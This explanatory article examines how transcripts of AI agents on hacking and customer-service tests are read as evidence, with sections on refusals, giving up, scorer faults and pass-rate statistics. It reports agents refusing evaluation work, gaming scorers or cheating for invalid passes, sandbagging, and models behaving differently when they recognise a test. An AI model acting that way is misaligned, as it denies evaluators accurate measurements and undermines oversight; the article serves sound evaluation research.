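# Reading agent transcripts as evidence in dangerous capability assessments

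## What an agent transcript is and what an assessment needs from it

A dangerous capability assessment is a judgment, based on tests and other evidence, of whether an AI model could enable or cause severe harm. AI developers and government institutes make these assessments, often before a release, in fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Much of the evidence comes from agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The software that supplies the tools, prompts and loop is called the scaffold. An evaluator gives the agent a task, an automatic scorer marks the attempt as solved or unsolved, and the evaluator publishes a pass rate, which is the share of attempts or tasks marked as solved.

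Every attempt also leaves a transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reads its own transcripts. Its 2025 case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task, consisting of the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. A transcript can run to dozens of pages, and for a long time few people outside the testing teams paid transcripts much attention. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a talk from July 2025, Ududec observed that reporting concentrates on what agents accomplish and leaves out how they do it.

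### A capture-the-flag task, step by step

Capture-the-flag tasks are a standard exercise for such tests in cybersecurity. The organisers of a hacking competition hide a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate security flaw in a system, and a contestant proves the break-in by submitting the string. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tests agents on 40 of these tasks, taken from four professional-level competitions. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics and the reverse engineering of compiled programs. The first human team to solve each task took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. Without hints, the agents tested in 2024 solved only tasks that the first human team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

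The following transcript is invented, and far shorter than a real one. It opens with the *instruction*, which consists of a system message followed by the task. The system message states that the agent controls a Linux machine and lists its tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a tool for submitting flags. The task describes a test machine named depot, which runs a small service that stores users' notes. The agent has a guest account and a copy of the service's source code, and the flag has the form flag{...}.

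The model now writes its first piece of *reasoning*, a sentence saying that it should read the code before it touches the service. It also makes a *tool call*, a command that prints the source file, and the scaffold returns the *output*, eighty lines of Python, to the model. In its next piece of reasoning, the model notes that the service checks whether a visitor has logged in, but never checks whether the note they ask for is their own. The agent logs in as a guest and requests note number 1. The output is the administrator's note, which contains flag{paper-lantern}. The agent passes that string to the submission tool (the *submission*), the scorer compares it with the stored answer, and the transcript ends with a *score* of 1.

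Set-ups differ in ways a reader has to know about. In UK AISI's case study, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once, or used up 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write). The agent could submit as many guesses as it liked. Whenever the model wrote a message without a tool call, the scaffold inserted a prompt urging it to carry on, so a "user" message halfway through one of these transcripts came from software, not a person.

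Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. They also want it to include the scorer's input, rules and decision, since scoring can go wrong too. How much of the record a reader needs depends on the question. The execution loop may be enough to spot a clever intermediate step, but judging whether an agent broke the rules requires the full instructions that set them.

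A score of 0 or 1 discards nearly all of this. To recover some of it, Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into a sequence of questions, each scored separately. In one run on a web task, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed the question asking which file contained the flaw. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered all the remaining questions correctly and captured the flag.

### From a score to a risk

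Assessments help developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has committed to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reported in 2026 that its members' cyber thresholds mostly fall into two types. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can run an attack from start to finish with no human involved. Crossing either can lead to stronger safeguards or to limits on development and release.

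OpenAI's model Astra is a recent case. The scores of the company's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", its second-highest capability level. On August 6, 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for Astra. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. OpenAI based its conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all of the model's activity as an agent.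 It released Astra in September with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

A pass rate doesn't directly measure whether a model has reached a threshold like that, so evaluators have to infer it. Kirgis and colleagues separate the steps in this inference. One is from the score to the capability, which requires asking whether the agent scored well because it has the skill or badly because it lacks it. Another is from the capability to what would happen outside the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Scores record performance, so evaluators have to use them to infer the competence that a threshold concerns. To assess risk, they also have to consider who can use the model, what safeguards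 surround it and how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

The inference from an agent's capability to its effect in the outside world has known weaknesses. A capture-the-flag agent is told that there is a flag to find, but a real attacker has no such assurance. Zhang and colleagues concede that each task typically tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion may chain several flaws together, though they still consider well-chosen tasks effective proxies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. For reasons like these, the Frontier Model Forum advises against using any single evaluation to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI did not base its decision about Astra on public benchmarks, whose solutions may have been in the training data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's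 Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a new test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and separate expert-led work against a hardened browser and operating system.

Transcripts help most with inferring a model's capability from its score. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) depends heavily on that inference if it includes the claim that a model *cannot* do something.

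### Spurious failures and invalid passes

Suppose an attempt at the depot task scores 0. The transcript might show that the agent read the source code, didn't notice the missing check and spent its whole budget guessing passwords, which is some evidence of inability. It might instead show that the program for contacting the service was missing from the agent's machine, so every call returned an error. It might also show that the model wrote that it could not help with hacking and stopped, or that it submitted the right flag and a faulty scorer rejected it. These last three cases are spurious failures, meaning that the attempt failed for some reason other than a lack of the tested capability.

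Problems other than a lack of capability can lower an agent's score enough to matter. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, who raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% by installing missing Python packages. On CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published scientific results, overly strict limits on numerical answers caused Claude Opus 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 17%. UK AISI found cases of agents refusing or giving up among 6,390 of its own hacking transcripts, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that such failures may not indicate a limit on capability. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is another such problem.

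The boundary is not sharp. One definition, from the UK AISI case study, is a failure that would disappear with slightly more elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A failure caused by a missing package is easy to classify. An agent that gives up after twenty minutes is harder to classify, because a firmer prompt might fix the problem or might only make the agent work longer before failing, and the transcript alone is not enough to determine which.

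If the attempt scores 1, the agent may have found the flaw as described above, but it may also have produced the flag at once because a published solution was in its training data, looked the answer up, guessed it, or interfered with the scorer. An invalid pass is an attempt scored as solved that does not show the capability the task was meant to test. Some invalid passes come from cheating, which means taking a shortcut that the task's rules or purpose exclude, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Others come from memory or luck, without any rule being broken.

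Spurious failures make a model look too weak, and invalid passes make it look too strong. Underestimating the model is usually the more serious mistake in a dangerous capability assessment. A developer may release it with too few safeguards, and any user who installs a missing package or talks the model out of a refusal can then use the capability. Overestimating the model can also do harm by keeping a useful tool from people who defend systems. Both errors can occur in the same test and roughly cancel out, so the pass rate looks plausible even though the wrong tasks were counted as passes.

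### Solved once, or solved every time

The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models generate text partly at random. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and have to decide how to combine the results. The two common measures for this have confusingly similar names.

Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get things right every time. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

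pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas go through every possible group of k attempts out of the n. Pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success, and pass^k the share that contain nothing else. For a whole test, the evaluator averages over the tasks.

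*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. The same ten attempts yield these figures:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2% |

There are 45 ways to pick eight attempts out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, which gives the 2.2%. This counting formula is right on average over many sets of ten, though the estimate from any single set can be far off. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives about 17%, and for pass^k this shortcut is too high on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k is consistently too low.

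Gaps of this size occur in practice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. The share it solved in all 20 attempts is probably even lower, because the paper calculates pass^20 with the shortcut. GPT-5.2, for example, has a listed pass^20 of 11.75% but solved only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 attempts.

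The right measure for a danger assessment depends on the attack. Pass@k better reflects the risk when an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, while reliability matters more when one failed attempt would raise the alarm. Neither measure sets an upper limit on what the model might do later. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and does not predict or bound its performance after further training.

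The two measures are also vulnerable to different errors. A single invalid pass is enough for pass@10 to count a task as solved when the agent has never properly solved it, while a single spurious failure can distort pass^k about as much. If both failures in the *AgentWorld* example turned out to be crashes of the test machine and the evaluator excluded them, all eight remaining runs would be successes, and pass^8 would rise from 2.2% to 100%.

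### Whether only outcomes matter

Some people would object that reading transcripts misses the point because only outcomes matter. Kirgis and colleagues describe this objection with the phrase "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by a route nobody foresaw has still shown capability, and evaluators should not prescribe the route. If they worry about costly or reckless actions, they can test for those separately. The objection has real force in hacking, where most of the skill is in finding a way in that the designer overlooked.

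They reply that the objection confuses evaluation with deployment. A test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so the evaluator needs to know whether a success would survive a small change of scaffold, environment or model. Suppose two agents both submit flag{paper-lantern}. One noticed that the service never checks who owns a note, and the other remembered the string. If the flag is changed, the first agent still finds it but the second fails. Both got the same score, so an evaluator could have predicted this difference only by reading the transcripts.

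That seems decisive when the agent remembered or looked up the answer, but less so when the shortcut itself takes skill. If an agent broke into the scorer instead of the note service, its pass on a web security task would be invalid, but the break-in would still be evidence that a cyber assessor should keep. Kirgis and colleagues allow that successes of the wrong kind can show "*some* (possibly important) capability". A reader who rejects such a pass therefore needs to record what the agent did to get it.

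The objection is even weaker for failures. A model can fail a task because it refuses or because it lacks the ability, but a refusal is poor evidence of what the same model would do for someone who got past the refusal.

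## AISI's 6,390 hacking transcripts and the failures that did not show inability

UK AISI learned how badly refusals can distort a test by reviewing transcripts from its own hacking evaluations, and it published the case study in October 2025. It had given nine models ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. This produced 6,390 transcripts, 710 per model, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Two developers had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI withheld the models' names and labelled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest.

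All nine models used the same scaffold, a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls known as ReAct. Each had a Linux machine with a command line, Python, two programs for taking compiled software apart and a tool for submitting flags. The evaluators' 144-word system message included instructions to work without help from a user and to be tenacious. An attempt ended only when the model submitted the right flag or reached its text limit. If a model stopped trying before then, the scaffold kept prompting it to continue.

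The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

The researchers then read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks, looking for signs of bugs or weak elicitation. They also used software to measure the transcripts' length and composition, such as how many messages contained a tool call. Finally, they ran targeted checks, which included searches for fixed phrases and scans in which GPT-4.1 judged whether a message amounted to a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved.

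### Refusals

The most serious fault involved B4. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the apology into the flag submission tool, which rejected it as a wrong answer, and then B4 apologised again. It called the tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of about 85 per attempt.

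A routine check of tool use would have missed B4's refusals. Nearly every message in this scaffold should contain a tool call, and B4 was the only one of developer B's models to meet that standard, because it refused through tool calls. Finding the problem required checking which tools B4 called. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it hardly used the command line or Python.

B4's behaviour is a hard refusal, meaning the model openly declines the task. In a soft refusal, the model stops engaging without openly declining. Kirgis and colleagues list both as threats to credible evaluation because an automatic scorer records them as ordinary failures.

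B5 is less clear, and the institute's two publications describe it differently. According to UK AISI's blog post, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the developer's policy-violation detector in 30%. The UK AISI case study attributes both figures to the same model, B5 (10% and 31%), and reports the refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts, which the blog post leaves out. Someone who read only the blog post would think the worst refusal rate was 10%. The case study is the better source because B4's transcript lengths independently support the 30% refusal figure.

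The blog post's figures for B5 may also overstate how many attempts it refused. The search counted a transcript if the phrase or the policy flag appeared in it even once. That is a fair measure of refused attempts for B4, whose long transcripts contained almost nothing but apologies, but B5 may have continued working after some of its flags. When GPT-4.1 labelled individual messages from a small set of transcripts, it found almost no refusals by B5.

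These findings make the tie between A4 and B5 at 55% harder to interpret. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so scattered refusals would have barely lowered B5's score. If the refusals instead blocked all ten attempts at certain tasks, B5 was better at hacking than its score indicates. A4's score may also be too low, because A4 hardly used its reasoning mode even though the evaluators had set reasoning to "high".

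### Giving up

A1, B2 and B3 typically made a first attempt at a task and then gradually stopped working on it. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. One message from A1 began, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration", and then explained that the attempt had failed because A1 lacked access to the necessary files. The typical message from these three models was close to 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the others. Their messages grew longer during an attempt, and the models called fewer tools as the messages lengthened.

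UK AISI scanned unsolved tasks and found similar statements in 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3. All three had tool-call rates below 75%, and the UK AISI blog post mentions two agents below 50%. The scaffold's repeated prompts to continue filled up the model's context window, which may have further worsened its performance.

Some of these requests for help seem reasonable. One of the sample prompts that the institute wrote to resemble its real ones contains only the hint "Check your first step before you leap" and the format of the flag. A person given only that might also ask for more information.

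The case study doesn't show whether these models could have solved the tasks if they had kept going, because nobody reran the tasks with a different prompt or scaffold. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from later joint tests by government bodies from several countries, with UK AISI leading the cybersecurity part. The testers ran two openly released models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of capture-the-flag tasks. With the standard prompt, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, and Model E in fewer than 10%.

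Model E kept working until it hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. Model F gave up somewhat less often, in 30% to 33% of failures, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but its success rate on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 55.6%. For these two models, giving up looks more like a symptom of being stuck than a cause of failure. This may not hold for stronger models, or for a prompt written specifically to keep an agent working.

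Faults in the test itself can also make it hard to tell why an agent failed. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of a broken environment, such as timeouts and missing files, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. But most of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so an error message in a failed transcript isn't proof that the error caused the failure.

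The newest models in the 2025 study already rarely gave up in the way seen in A1. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long software projects, more recent agents stopped early mostly because they had decided that the work was finished. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time available. Many agents had explained away evidence of a defect in their own session. A search for phrases like "the task can't be solved" would miss all of these cases. Such cases are probably less common in capture-the-flag tests that allow unlimited guesses, because the agent learns at once that a flag is wrong.

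### Correcting a pass rate for refusals

An evaluator who finds a model like B4 has to decide whether to count refusals in its pass rate. For example, a hypothetical model that made 710 attempts, refused 213 of them (30%) and solved 142 has a pass rate of 142/710, or 20%. If the evaluator leaves out the refusals, the pass rate rises to 142/497, or 28.6%.

Without refusals, the model would have reached a success rate of 28.6% only if the refused attempts had gone as well as the others. The rate could have been anywhere from 20%, if the model had failed all 213 refused attempts, to 50%, if it had solved them all.

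Where the true figure falls in that range depends largely on which tasks the model refused. Suppose 36 of the 71 tasks are fairly easy and 35 are hard. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise. For the last row, the evaluator applies each group's success rate to all attempts in that group, including the refused ones.

| | All refusals on hard tasks | All refusals on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
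| Easy tasks solved when engaged | 135 of 360 (37.5%) | 120 of 147 (81.6%) |
| Hard tasks solved when engaged | 7 of 137 (5.1%) | 22 of 350 (6.3%) |
| Pass rate without refusals | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Estimate for all 710 attempts | 21.5% | 44.5% |

The corrected figure is too high in the first case, because dropping the refusals removes mostly hard tasks from the calculation, and far too low in the second. An evaluator can reduce the bias by making this adjustment separately for each task. But if the model refused a task all ten times, the evaluator has no success rate to apply, and the accurate result for that task is "not tested".

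*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate how a computer environment would respond to an action, recorded 3,696 refusals from four Claude models, and they were more common on some kinds of items than others. Anthropic's cyber safeguards, which block requests that could enable cyberattacks, accounted for 99.4% of the refusals. The benchmark scores refusals as failures because a simulator that won't answer is of no use. That rule is sensible for measuring usefulness, but in a dangerous capability assessment it would wrongly treat refusals as evidence of inability.

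Cybench results in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) show how far off both figures can be. Each model had three attempts at each of 39 challenges, 117 attempts in all. Claude Fable 5 refused all of them before calling any tools, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its ability, and excluding refusals leaves no attempts to score. The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before and after OpenAI verified their account. The middle column below is calculated from their counts.

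| Model | First run, all attempts | First run, without refusals | Run after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 98.7% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 86.9% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

Sol's raw score of 9.4% was badly misleading, and using it to rule out a dangerous capability would have been a serious mistake. Excluding refusals gives a much better estimate, though it is probably too high. The scaffold ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected, and longer attempts had more chances to trigger one, so the remaining attempts may have been mostly quick, easy solves. However, the comparison between runs before and after verification isn't a controlled experiment. Luna did worse after verification even on the raw figures, so something besides refusals must have differed between the runs, if only chance. The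 later scores also count any remaining refusals as failures.

Preventing refusals is better than correcting for them afterwards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this when it compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models, by testing the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Evaluators without that access can report the raw score, the number of refusals and the tasks on which they occurred.

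### How much a sample can miss

UK AISI acknowledges weaknesses in its study. Its readers followed no fixed protocol, so they did not record the presence or absence of each feature consistently across transcripts. Later work has set out a procedure for doing this. GPT-4.1 scanned only a subset of the transcripts, one message at a time, and did not see the models' hidden reasoning. The researchers spot-checked its labels but did not measure their accuracy. Cost was a minor part of the difficulty. Scanning ten failed attempts from each of the nine models for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost roughly £2,100 per statement.

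Unchecked labels can be entirely wrong. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 simulated attacks, the software logged 91 refusals by Claude, but all 91 were error messages from an overloaded server. The phrase searches behind B4's 30% are more reliable here because they matched the wording of the refusals and the transcript lengths pointed to the same share.

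The case study suggests that a better protocol would include a sampling procedure that limits how common an unseen problem could be. The mathematics is simple. Suppose a reader draws 60 transcripts at random and finds no refusals. If a share p of all the transcripts contained one, the chance of drawing 60 without any would be about (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

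If refusals made up more than 4.9% of the transcripts, the chance of finding none in a sample this size would be less than one in twenty. This makes 4.9% the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For samples of more than about 30, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer, here 5%. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial records no cases of a side effect.

With a limit of 5%, about 320 of the 6,390 transcripts could still be affected, and they could all come from one model. Suppose B4 had refused 213 times and no other model had refused. Those refusals would make up only 3.3% of the collection, and a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 13% of the time. If the sample were spread evenly over nine models, it would include six or seven transcripts from each, and seven transcripts without a refusal rule out only a refusal rate above about 35%.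 To get the 5% limit for each model, the reader needs 60 transcripts from each, or 540 in total. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, likewise applies the rule to subgroups such as age groups.

The calculation requires a random sample, but the 2025 readers chose failed attempts from ten tasks. They read no successes at that stage, so they could not have noticed invalid passes. The UK AI Security Institute now reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

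How well readers recognise refusals also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If a transcript reader recognises only four out of five refusals, the upper limit on the refusal rate from 60 clean transcripts rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. A reader who doesn't recognise soft refusals at all can't put any limit on how often they occur, however many transcripts they read.

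## A procedure for turning reading into counts, worked on two benchmarks

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of protocol that UK AISI's readers lacked, one that lets evaluators count how often a behaviour occurs. The team includes researchers from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities. As an example, they build a scanner (an automatic check that runs over many transcripts) to find refusals on Cybench.

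### Seven steps from a question to a count

| Step | What it produces in the Cybench example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | A broad question: did the test work as intended? |
| 2. Prepare the transcripts | A database of 1,247 complete transcripts |
| 3. Explore them | Notes on recurring behaviour, such as agents declining steps as "too dangerous" |
| 4. Refine the question | A question about something observable: do refusals explain the failures? |
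| 5. Develop a scanner | A prompt and a rubric (written labelling rules) with four labels |
| 6. Validate it | A measure of how often the scanner agrees with a person |
| 7. Use the results | Refusal counts for each model, and a list of attempts to rerun |

Discarding the wrong runs in step 2 can ruin a result. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the customer-service test τ-bench, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found an example in the original test. Its software treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, and left out any attempt in which they persisted. The small model Qwen3.5-4B, which often produced empty responses, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted the omitted attempts as failures. An evaluator should therefore drop a run only if something other than the model caused the error.

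For step 3, Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some passes and some failures, of varying lengths, and then the transcripts where the score is most likely to mislead. These include scores close to a pass mark, tasks with mixed results across repeated attempts, and attempts that hit a token limit or a tool error. Cases where a model solves a hard task but fails an easier one also deserve an early look, as do successes with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found the answer instead of working it out, as Kirgis and colleagues note of some Cybench runs. In a long transcript, it may be enough to read the beginning and end, or the five messages on either side of an event. A sample chosen this way is good for finding problems but not for estimating how common they are.

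The researchers first searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models, especially those of different generations, refuse in different words. One exception was UK AISI's model B4, which kept repeating the same apology. In hacking transcripts, a word like "dangerous" can also describe a flaw in a program, so the search may flag agents that are working normally.

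They then had a language model scanner read whole transcripts and choose among four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). The scanner had to read past the first apology because some agents refuse and later comply. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts, then on twenty. It sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its job in the prompt. They also advise asking a scanner to explain its decision and cite the relevant messages before it gives a label, which makes the label easier to check.

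To validate the scanner, one researcher labelled a sample of transcripts by hand. The scanner's choice among the four labels matched the researcher's 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a refusal occurred, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour) and recall (the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags).

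These figures are better as an illustration than as evidence about scanners. The paper describes 400 attempts in one place and 1,247 transcripts in another, and it names first GPT-5 and then Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the scanner. The researchers also changed the rubric after seeing the validation results and tested the new version against the same sample, so the second test was not independent.

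The change itself would be a mistake in a dangerous capability assessment. It extended "indirect refusal" to agents that abandon a task and claim it can't be solved. Some of those agents are stuck, as Model F seemed to be in the joint government tests. Giving up should have a separate label, because counting it as refusal would make a model look as if it were holding back an ability it may not have.

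The researchers built their scanner in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners, including ones for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US centre helped shape the tool's features. The tool also reads transcripts from other systems, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Transluce's Docent is a similar tool.

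### From labels to a claim about the score

Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles, mostly about what an evaluator can conclude from such labels. The first is to choose a validity target, which can be whether the score reflects capability, whether the capability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything unsafe along the way. The choice determines which errors matter. A scanner meant to find agents that deleted a database should above all avoid misses, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. But if the aim is to estimate how much some behaviour lowers the success rate, false alarms and misses both distort the estimate.

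The second principle is to check that the record is complete for that purpose. For example, a reader can't relate a behaviour to success if the log doesn't record which attempts succeeded.

Third, people should check the labels on a sample of held-out transcripts, which weren't used to write the rubric, with similar numbers from each class. A balanced sample like this can overstate recall. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts as refusals. A person reads all 50 and agrees with 45, then reads 50 of the other 950 and finds one refusal that the scanner missed. The scanner caught 45 of the 46 refusals in the sample, or 98%. But one miss in 50 suggests about 19 among the 950, so the real recall is closer to 45 of 64, or 70%.

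The last principle is to relate labels to outcomes before claiming that a behaviour had an effect. The first check is how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed attempts. If cheating appears almost only in failed attempts, it can't have inflated the score much. The next is the risk ratio, which is the success rate of attempts with the label divided by the success rate of attempts without it. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

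Here is an invented example with 100 attempts, in 20 of which the agent tried to use a command that its machine lacked.

| | Missing command | No missing command | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5 of 20 solved (25%) | 40 of 80 solved (50%) | 0.5 |
| Easy tasks | 3 of 4 solved (75%) | 36 of 48 solved (75%) | 1 |
| Hard tasks | 2 of 16 solved (12.5%) | 4 of 32 solved (12.5%) | 1 |

When all the attempts are pooled, a missing command appears to halve the chance of success, but within each group it makes no difference. The agents ran into missing commands mostly on hard tasks, which they usually failed anyway. With enough data, statistical models can adjust for the task and the AI model in this way, but Kirgis and colleagues still warn against causal claims without an experiment. An experiment would be easy here, since it only requires installing the command and running the tasks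 again.

### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated their approach on τ-Bench Airline, the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. These tasks test customer service, but the method carries over to tests of dangerous capabilities. In each task the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. An answer key lists the correct actions.

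The researchers wanted to know whether the test underestimated the capabilities of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that the more capable agents failed relatively often, which may point to a flaw in the task. They used these tasks to develop a rubric for deciding whether a failure was due to the agent or the test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric in Docent, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

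They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the conflicts. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer's booking has changed or ended, but the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate straight away, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

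Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test showed only about half of the agents' capability.

They also used the transcripts to assess how the agents would cope with real customers. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

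### What removing tasks does to a score

The correction nearly doubled pass^5, from 20.8% to 40.0%, because it halved the number of tasks from 50 to 25. No agent did any better, since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks and 40.0% of 25 is 10. The removed tasks had an average pass^5 of only about 1.6%, so removing them would have raised the score just as much if they had been sound but very hard.

The 40.0% figure is a fair estimate for the whole test only if the agents would do as well on repaired versions of the 25 tasks as on the others. Their average across the whole test could range from 20%, if they reliably solved none of the repaired tasks, to 70%, if they reliably solved all of them.

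Choosing tasks after seeing the results can also introduce bias, since removing the lowest-scoring half of any test raises the average. Kirgis and colleagues limited this bias by naming a specific fault in every task they removed, such as a wrong name in a database, which is a fault whatever the agents scored. But they used low scores to guide their search for faults. Their rubric also covered only failed attempts, so the only scoring errors it could identify were failures that should have been passes.

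Other reviewers mostly agree that the faults are real. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already audited the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. The two groups agreed on 41 tasks, compared with about 25 expected if each had flagged the same number at random. Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing their own.

The size of the effect is less certain, and it depends on the measure. Princeton University's agent leaderboard, HAL, has separate pages for a cleaned set of 26 tasks and for all 50 tasks. The 13 agents on the first page average 62% per attempt, and those on the second average 44%. If both pages cover the same agents, they passed about a quarter of their attempts at the 24 excluded tasks, so many of those tasks were not impossible. Agents passed them occasionally but almost never five times out of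 five, which is why the correction looks so much larger in pass^5.

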